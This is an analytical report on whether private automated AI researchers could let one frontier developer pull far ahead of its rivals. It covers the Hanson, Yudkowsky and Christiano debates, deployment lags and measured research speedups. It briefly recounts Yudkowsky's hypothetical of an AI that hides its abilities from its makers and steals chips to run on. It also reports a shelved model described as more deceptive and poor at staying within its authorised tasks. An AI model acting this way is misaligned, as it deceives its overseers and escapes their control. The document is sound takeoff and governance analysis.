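# Automated AI research inside one developer and the limits competition sets on its lead

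## The argument that competition keeps AI progress smooth

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. To improve on its last model, it needs skilled researchers and engineers, ideas about what to try, very large numbers of specialised chips, and training data. Its rivals need the same research inputs and mostly get them from the same places. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Ideas also spread through papers and products that anyone can study. A few suppliers sell chips to everybody, and much of the data comes from the public internet.

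If AI developers compete, it seems that none of them should get far ahead. When several rich companies work on the same research problems, one of them will find each improvement soon after it becomes possible, which leaves few large improvements for a single team to find all at once. When a team does find one, the others can hire its engineers or imitate its product. This report uses the term "competitive smoothing" for the way rivalry over shared research inputs keeps progress gradual and leads small.

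Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains why it matters whether this argument is right. If AI improves gradually across many companies, governments get some warning, and the outcome depends on the usual messy political and economic competition. If one group reaches advanced AI suddenly, that group controls the process. In the extreme case, it would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

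But AI systems can also do AI research. An automated researcher is one that does so with little or no human help, and a developer could run thousands of copies of one that nobody outside the company can use. The escape argument is that this breaks competitive smoothing. People debated early versions of the argument long before any such system existed.

### Hanson on local and shared growth

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog they shared about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom"). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has identified a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to spend millions on improving them in secret. It may sell some minor patents, but it keeps the main improvements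 for its own tool developers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. If the tools are AI models, the business plan is close to what the escape argument describes.

Hanson's own answer was the case of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw what computers could do for tool-makers earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team, but its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across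 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks, shared standards and firms' dependence on one another's products narrow the gap. Unequal resources, past wins that make the next win easier, and designs in which a few crucial choices outweigh many small ones widen it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson was not sure he understood the addition, and he did not see that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

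By December Hanson thought the real sticking point was "locality". He could imagine the whole AI sector growing very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others if developers shared architectural standards and systems improved mostly by adding content, meaning small modular features. A dense run of powerful architectural insights would make such a lead easier to imagine. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2 to the power 20), but he judged even that to be nowhere near enough. In AI research he saw endless permutations of a few recycled architectures.

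Hanson's argument may apply less well to a large developer with automated researchers, because he was arguing against a scenario that involved a much smaller project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) excerpts his later description of that scenario, in which a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Frontier developers are much larger than that. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay from the newsletter Interconnects, describes two or three labs consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Hanson's own list includes these among the conditions that widen gaps.

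Engelbart's work is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because his tools helped people write, share and find documents, but people still had to do the research. A company with thousands of automated researchers might produce the thousands of small insights in-house. It would still lack users, the other half of Hanson's community, as long as it kept the system to itself.

### Christiano's case

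Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the gradualist side a decade later. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defined the disagreement in terms of economic growth. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even this is much faster than current growth. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now takes about 25 years to double, on Alexander's figure. Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow, and Alexander put Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

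The essay rests on two premises. The first is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as the better one.

Christiano argued that if a developer can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much, train a system that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. A rival could likewise have spent less, sooner, on a smaller but still large military advantage and used it to take the leader's resources. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. The profit and military arguments both depend on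 a competitor that can see the opportunity and act on it.

After Yudkowsky wrote a commentary on the essay in September 2021, he and Christiano argued in a chat about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo as a clear break in trend. Christiano replied that individual programmers had set the state of the art in Go until a large lab began working on it, and that technologies are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He expected people to spend "a boatload of money" on every technology relevant to powerful AI. He guessed that the figure was perhaps $1 billion a year at the time, and he was imagining investment "large enough to be essentially bottlenecked on the availability of skilled labor". He argued that anyone hoping to repeat AlphaGo would by then be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in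 cumulative R&D", which would already have made the easy improvements.

He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from an all-time total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also allowed that a new competitor with a faster rate of progress could win very large gains, but he bet that it would appear while its product was still slightly worse than the incumbents', so everyone could see it coming.

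If money is plentiful and skilled people are scarce, developers bid for the same people and none can hire them all, which is a large part of why the developers should stay roughly level. An automated researcher is skilled labour that its owner can copy as many times as it has chips to run the copies, and no rival can poach it. The bottleneck then shifts from people to chips, and one company may reach that point before the others do.

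Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually. At some point it would double the field's speed, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after three more months. But his forecast was about the speed of "the entire field". It does not settle whether one developer will double its speed while the rest carry on as before.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky had sketched something like that event a few hours earlier, in his commentary on the 2018 essay. In his story, a precursor system is already working on a dozen other experiments inside DeepMind, tentatively helping to build smaller AIs. The company then sets the next generation to work on itself and gets an AI substantially better at rebuilding AIs. The staff excitedly give it ten times the computing time. They debate whether to alert an outside contact and decide against it. The story ends with a system that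 hides its abilities from its makers and steals chips to run on. Yudkowsky insisted that this was one of many possible paths. He offered it as a counterexample to the idea that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have 95 percent of the impact.

The escape argument depends only on the first half of the story, in which the useful precursor worked inside the company, where competitors could not buy or examine it. It does not require anyone to lose control. This is a problem for the argument about six months of absurd profits, which assumes that the precursor goes on sale. If a developer finds that its precursor is worth more as a research worker than as a product, the profits do not appear, and rivals miss the signal that would have led them to hurry.

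Yudkowsky also objected that progress could jump at a threshold. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If a thousand neutrons go through ten thousand rounds, an average of 0.999 new neutrons each leaves effectively none, while an average of 1.001 leaves about 22 million. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI might come only days before a great one, which would give nobody time to react. Christiano thought such models were "bonkers". He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, with a visible trend leading up to the crossing. The two never agreed on a bet about this.

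The next day Yudkowsky added an objection about secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that are knowable but not yet widely known. He wrote that Christiano's view requires there to be no secrets on the way to powerful AI, so that nobody spends $1 billion on the crucial approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. He thought that much of the history of technology looked different, and that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had come from an area that the big spenders on transport were ignoring.

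This is a fair criticism of Christiano, but the escape argument does not depend on it. Every frontier developer can see that an automated researcher would be valuable. The argument requires only that one company has a working system while the others are still trying to build one, and does not require the research direction to be secret.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed industries where one firm leads even though its rivals spend heavily. Yudkowsky mentioned TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and asked how Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, could charge what Christiano estimated was a tenfold markup. Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much until recently, because it had sold few chips, and he predicted that the markup would not last. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. Chip design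 differs from AI research, but Nvidia's case suggests that a leader can stay ahead for several years even when many rich competitors have a lot to gain by catching up.

### Three claims that travel together

"AI progress will be smooth" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others.

Smooth progress can mean that the best AI system anywhere is only a little better than the best system of a month before. It can also mean that progress looks gradual to outsiders, who see released products and economic statistics, or that no developer is far ahead of the rest.

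Steady progress can look sudden to outsiders even when nobody hides anything. Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200, at the same rate of growth, changes everything in society. Release schedules also add steps. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano himself expected usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

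An invented example shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. Two developers start in January with systems that both score 100 on some measure of capability. The first has automated researchers that it keeps to itself, and its best internal system improves by 10 percent a month. The second relies on human researchers and improves by 3 percent a month. The first releases its January system and then nothing more for a year.

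After twelve months the first developer has a system at 314 and the second has one at 143. The difference is the capability gap. At its own pace, the second developer needs another 27 months to reach 314, and that delay is the leader's time lead. Progress was gradual, since each month's best system was a tenth better than the last, but the first developer's customers saw its product go from 100 to 314 in a day.

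Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff is compatible with one company pulling far ahead, because it sets a condition on world output regardless of who produces it. The opening of *Takeoff speeds* explicitly contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm. In 2021 he remarked that Google was already about 1 percent of the US economy, and that in his scenario Google and its peers might make up 10 to 20 percent. His definition therefore does not support the claim that no company will pull away. His reasoning about competitors who train a slightly worse system does bear on the size of leads, but that is a separate argument, and it could fail even if the slow takeoff happens as he described.

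### The escape argument in four premises

The example comes out as it does because of what it assumes. Stated generally, those assumptions are the premises of the escape argument:

1. The automated researchers are a private input, something that speeds research and that rivals can neither buy, hire nor copy for the time being.
2. They speed research a great deal.
3. Rivals' catching up does not speed up to match.
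4. The market does not force the leader to share.

Having private automated researchers gives a developer little lead if every other developer has built its own. The lead depends on how much better the leader's researchers are, how many it can afford to run, and how long those advantages last.

The relevant measure of speed is the effect on research as a whole. When Yudkowsky asked whether a tool that halved the time to write one paper would count, Christiano answered that he meant overall output, given "the actual realistic level of bottlenecking". Hanson had similarly complained in 2008 that anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, leave out diminishing returns, and get growth to infinity on paper. A real feedback loop has to be much stronger than everything that damps it. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) takes this side, accepting that self-improvement is real but denying that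 it leads to a fast takeoff. The natural test is to measure speed-ups at actual developers.

The result depends heavily on how well rivals catch up. If the leader still improves by 10 percent a month, but leaked ideas and departing engineers raise the follower's rate from 3 percent to 9, the scores after a year are 314 and 281, and the leader is little more than one month ahead instead of 27. Hanson's leaks could therefore erase most of the lead even if everything else in the argument were right. However, a follower that stays a constant number of months behind may still face a growing capability gap when progress accelerates, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued.

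Yudkowsky gives the premise about the market the least attention in his story. His imaginary lab finds ten times the computing time as soon as its staff get excited, but a real lab has to pay for it. Christiano expected the trillions to come largely from investors hoping for future profit, with revenues probably in the trillions as well. To earn that much, a developer has to sell something. If the best thing it has to sell is its automated researcher, its rivals will be among those who want to buy it.

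## When a research input is private to one developer

The first premise of the escape argument is that automated researchers are a private input, meaning that rivals cannot buy, hire or copy them for the time being. Very little in AI stays private for good, and an input is worth far less if a rival will have it in three weeks rather than three years.

It also helps to ask whether using an input in one place leaves less of it for use elsewhere. A company that owns one excellent microscope can look at one sample at a time, while a company that owns an excellent recipe can use it in all its factories at once. Economists call this property rivalry, and they call an owner's ability to keep others away from something excludability. The main inputs to AI research differ on both:

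| Input | Can rivals get it? | Does using it in one place leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Yes, by offering better pay or conditions | Yes |
| Published ideas | Yes, at once | No |
| Trade secrets | Only when someone leaks, leaves or rediscovers them | No |
| Chips | Yes, if suppliers have any left to sell | Yes |
| Model weights | Only if the owner publishes them or someone steals them | No |
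| Labour of automated researchers | Only if the owner sells it or a rival builds its own | Yes, because it occupies chips |

Human researchers are scarce, but they are not private to one developer, because any rich company can bid for them. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* mentions pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after staff, which is roughly what one would expect when companies compete for a few people who matter a great deal.

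Every frontier developer has private research inputs in the form of trade secrets, most of them small. The same essay describes AI research as a grinding search for modest gains in model design, training data and engineering tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that these add up to roughly a fourfold gain in efficiency each year at a single developer. A trick that makes training cheaper works in every training run a company does, so a large developer benefits more from a secret than a small one. Such secrets have existed alongside competitive smoothing for years, presumably because each developer has its own and people take them from job to job.

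Chips are hard to classify as either private or shared. Anyone with money can order them, but a chip in one company's data centre is of no use to another company. If suppliers have already sold next year's output, a rival with plenty of money may still be unable to expand.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. They are stored in a very large file, which the owner can copy at almost no cost. A developer that sells access over the internet keeps this file on servers it controls, so customers receive the model's answers but not its weights.

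The labour of automated researchers comes from running a model's weights on chips. This labour is private to the developer because the weights are, and the supply of chips limits how much of it the developer can use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that many copies could work in parallel around the clock for as long as computing power is available.

If a developer devotes *C* operations per second to running automated researchers, and the work of one human researcher takes *c* operations per second, the developer has the equivalent of *C*/*c* human researchers. It can increase this number by buying chips, which raises *C*, or by improving its software, which lowers *c*.

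### Thirty thousand researchers

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden give a numerical example in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their example starts with about 30,000 AIs inside one company, each at the level of top human experts and thinking at 30 times human speed.

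Davidson and Houlden define AI research as fully automated once a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. A company with 1,000 researchers would get 30,000 automated ones, which do as much thinking as 900,000 people.

They also check that a company would have enough computing power to run so many. They assume that training the model takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations at 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, which is a little under four months, and that the company then runs the model on the same amount of computing power. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and they assume that an operation in the AI is as useful for research as one in an expert's brain. Dividing 10<sup>21</sup> by 10<sup>15</sup> gives a million human equivalents, or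 1,000 for each of the original researchers, which is close to the 900 in the definition.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the brain. If the AI needs ten times as many operations as a brain to do the same research, the company has 100,000 human equivalents instead of a million, or about 3,000 AIs at 30 times human speed. If half the chips are serving customers, that number halves. Davidson and Houlden say they could have defined full automation by anything from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase in labour, and chose a point in between. Calling the AIs "top experts" also goes beyond the definition, which only requires each AI to be as good as the person it replaces.

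The 30,000 researchers are a worked example, not a forecast, but the order of magnitude is not unusual. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* predicted in early 2026 that the effective workforce of each leading American developer would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

The limit set by chips also loosens as the software improves. In Forethought's illustration, effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, eventually rises a millionfold with no new chips. On an estimate that Davidson and Houlden take from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. The 30,000 AIs would become 30 million, thinking at 120 times human speed. Progress might not go that far, but a private model could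 still be worth more than an equally private stock of chips, because the model can be used to improve itself and the improvement applies to all its copies.

### What a rival can rent

How private this labour is depends on what the developer sells.

If a developer sells the same model that its own researchers use, on the day they start using it, a rival can rent the same automated researcher, and the input is mostly no longer private. The developer still has some advantages. It pays what the computing costs, while the rival pays the listed price. It can serve itself first when computing runs short. It can also let the model work on its entire codebase, whereas a rival that did so would be sending its trade secrets to a competitor's servers.

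The contract may rule out the most valuable use as well. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid them from using Claude, its family of models, to build a competing product or train competing models. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of the terms. Evidently OpenAI found a rival's model worth using, and Anthropic was able to detect the use. A small start-up with a few ordinary accounts would be much harder to catch. A developer that loses access to one model can also often rent a similar one elsewhere, so a contract makes an input private only if the model has no close substitute.

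A developer may instead sell the model some months after its own researchers got it. The deployment lag is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and rivals' access to it. Each model stops being private at the end of its lag, but by then the developer's researchers have moved on to a newer one. With a steady six-month lag, the developer always works with tools six months ahead of the ones it sells.

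The value of this lag depends on how fast the developer's systems improve. If its best system improves by 10 percent a month, then with a six-month lag its researchers use a system 77 percent better than the one on sale. At 3 percent a month, the difference is 19 percent. Whatever the automated researchers discovered during the lag can also remain a trade secret after the model goes on sale.

The developer may also sell a deliberately weaker version, such as a smaller model or the same model with less computing time for each question. The difference between the two versions is then private, with no set end date. The developer can keep the full version in-house until a competitor's product forces it to offer something better, and outsiders may not know that a better version exists. Rivals still get something from the weaker version, since they can try to train their own models on its outputs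 (distillation).

The developer's remaining option is to never sell the model. This resembles Hanson's UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its best tools for its own tool-makers. Everything about the model stays private until a rival builds an equivalent or someone leaks or steals the weights. Rivals cannot study its answers, only the products it helps to make. The policy is also costly, because chips running the model for internal research earn nothing from customers.

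If a rival has built an equally good system of its own, the two advantages cancel under any of these policies, and only the difference in *C* remains. A company with twice as much spare computing power has twice the automated labour, so the companies are again competing over chips.

A rival with a slightly worse system may be able to make up the difference with more chips. If its model needs twice the computing for the same work, twice the chips will be enough. If its model cannot do some part of the work, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, more copies may not help much. The first premise of the escape argument therefore requires both secrecy and that rivals be unable to build a good substitute for as long as the head start is supposed to last.

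### How long developers hold models back

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Its report on the workshop found that frontier companies often use new models to advance their own research before releasing them. Some deployment lag is therefore normal, but it is much harder to find out how long the lag usually is.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026 (METR, 2026). A working version must therefore have existed at least two weeks before customers could use it, and Anthropic's own staff could have started using it earlier.

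For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The appendix lists four models that Anthropic had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the details in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). One model dates from 2022. The other three finished training in 2026: "Model 2" in July, "Model 3" in August or September, and "Model 4" in September or October.

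METR published the assessment on 5 November. If Anthropic's researchers began using each model as soon as its training ended, they had by then used Model 4 for between a few days and two months, and Model 2 for more than three months. The models were still unreleased, so these periods had not ended. But the figures may overstate how long Anthropic makes customers wait for a product, because developers train some models as experiments and drop others when something better comes along.

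The appendix also gives an idea of how much better the internal model was on AECI, an Anthropic index that combines results on many benchmarks into one score. According to 新智元, Model 4 scored 178.6, while two public models, Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4's lead of 4.1 points over Opus 5.5 is about twice the gap between the two public models. Anthropic clearly had a better model than it was selling, at least on benchmarks. It is much less clear how much 4.1 points would help someone doing research, and the escape argument depends on the answer.

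Developers sometimes hold a model back for reasons largely unrelated to its release schedule. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in 2026, so other companies could not buy access to it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

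A company can keep using a model it has decided not to sell, so a safety decision can unintentionally create a private research input. If developers are most nervous about releasing their most capable models, the deployment lag will tend to grow as models become more useful for research. Using a formal model of two competing firms, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

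GPT-6.1 Astra is a doubtful example of such an advantage. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. An automated researcher with those faults might misreport its results or need constant checking, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff wanted to keep using Astra. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping a model private because it is too good to share or because it is not good enough to trust.

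### What outsiders cannot see

The public learns about automated AI research almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and CSET describes those releases as patchy. It adds that early transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on signs of automated research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise predicted that the automation would happen almost entirely out of public view.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was unusually close, but there were limits on what METR could see and publish. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and surveys of employees, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information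 from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

That explanation is some evidence for the first premise, because it suggests that Anthropic believes it knows things about research that its rivals do not know and could use. This belief does not prove the premise, since Anthropic has an obvious interest in guarding its secrets whether or not they are worth much. The redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how valuable the secrets are.

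A published account can also differ from the internal one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

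METR saw both the public and non-public versions of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A competitor or government official with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

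Even the evidence a company offers may be weak. An earlier review by METR (2026) examined what Anthropic's February report said about automated research, including a survey of how staff used the company's models. The reviewers objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate to establish this. They also objected that the report's argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation. That omission matters for a head start because a developer could gain on its rivals while people were still doing part of the work.

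A company could easily count some of what is missing. Chan and colleagues propose that developers track how many human researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power among different uses, and how much of their research budget goes on capital rather than staff. The division of computing power would be especially useful for the escape argument, because it would help to show how large *C* is, and so how many automated researchers a company could be running. Outsiders would still need to know when the company first put a model to work and how good that model was.

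Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the figures on computing and capital confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets and show whether automation was growing, but not whether most of it was happening inside one company.

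## How much faster automated researchers make one developer

Private automated researchers disrupt competitive smoothing only if they speed up research a great deal. Published figures on this speedup measure different things. Some count the tasks finished by AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a job in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. Others track researcher output, such as the number of experiments each person runs. A few measure capability progress, or how fast a company's models improve.

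The share of tasks that agents automate, the rise in researcher output and the speedup in model progress can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A researcher spends five days on a project, two writing code and three planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. Agents then take over 100 percent of the coding and do it almost instantly. The researcher now finishes a project in three days, so researcher output rises by 67 percent. But if half of the company's progress comes from research and half from buying more chips, its models improve only 33 percent faster.

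The escape argument is about capability progress, which is the hardest of these to measure and has the fewest data.

### The tasks that agents finish

The best task-level figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests by how long each would have taken a person. For tasks of two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

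Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of jobs watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the other 75 percent as failures, though some of those jobs may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

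As a rough estimate, if agents finished 46 percent of a researcher's work and everything else took as long as before, the researcher would get through 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9 times as much. The work that agents do badly soon limits the gain. At OpenAI's rates, someone who used to split the week evenly between watching training runs and writing serving code would hand 52 percent of that week to agents and roughly double their output. If agents then became perfect at watching runs but no better at writing code, output would be only 2.7 times the original.

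This calculation probably overstates the speedup because it leaves out the time people spend explaining jobs to agents and checking the results. It also leaves out work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and that omission has the opposite effect.

OpenAI itself cautioned that it had changed its method for the comparison and that researchers may have changed which jobs they hand over. If researchers learned which jobs suit agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same, whereas if they started handing over harder jobs, the agents improved by more than the figures show.

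An earlier OpenAI account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Models can also finish a task without doing it well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.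 They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to choose between research results.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65 percent of Epoch AI's standard and Fable averaged 82 percent. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, so the 4.1-point lead of Anthropic's unreleased Model 4 may also understate how much more useful it is.

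Epoch AI's tests are limited evidence about frontier developers. Epoch's work is mostly analysis and writing, whereas a developer's agents spend much of their time on code that a computer can check. Also, a model whose work falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee an afternoon.

### More code and more experiments

OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful, because they keep using more of them. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October, $2,400. The heaviest tenth of users went from more than $7,000 a day to $23,000 or more. Emberson fitted a trend to the data for Epoch AI and reported the growth rate in the title, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

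At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. This figure measures spending on research and is weak evidence of how much research gets done. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. Spending quadrupled in two months, but part of that rise came from researchers switching to more expensive models, so useful work could have risen much less.

The September account includes some evidence about researchers' output. They were contributing code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Agents were also good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

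It is hard to know how much of this to credit to agents. OpenAI's supply of chips grew a lot over the same period, and people with more chips run more experiments regardless of who writes the code. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks and the work that is hardest to automate takes up more and more of people's time.

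OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, a team that lost 40 percent of its people would produce 60 percent as much, so agents that make up for the loss must multiply output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are a useful check on the spending figures. People who use several thousand dollars of AI a day seem to think it makes their teams less than twice as productive.

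### Whether the models improve faster

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

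At Google DeepMind, AI was writing most of the code, but the models improved no faster than before. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the hypothetical researcher with the five-day project.

On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a loose definition that a company could meet without any change in its pace. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, and a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in an interview. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on measurements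 of some kind, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression.

There is more evidence of a real acceleration at Anthropic than at any other company. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that scores on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

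METR's best guess was that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, it would therefore be 1.2 without AI. AI then makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches what OpenAI's researchers implied about headcount.

Much depends on that 80 percent, which outsiders can't check because of the redactions. Soon after METR published, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. nostalgebraist points out that this was an acceleration at OpenAI.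 Anthropic's trend stayed the same in 2024, then roughly doubled in slope in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year late.

The data fit an improved training method quite well, since that should raise the slope once and leave a new straight line. If automated researchers were helping to build better automated researchers, the line should keep getting steeper, and as far as anyone can tell from the public scores, it has not. But these scores are few and noisy, and one year is a short time to see a curve. METR also had internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and it already accepted that causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 speed-up. The public evidence does not settle how much of Anthropic's doubling comes from automated research.

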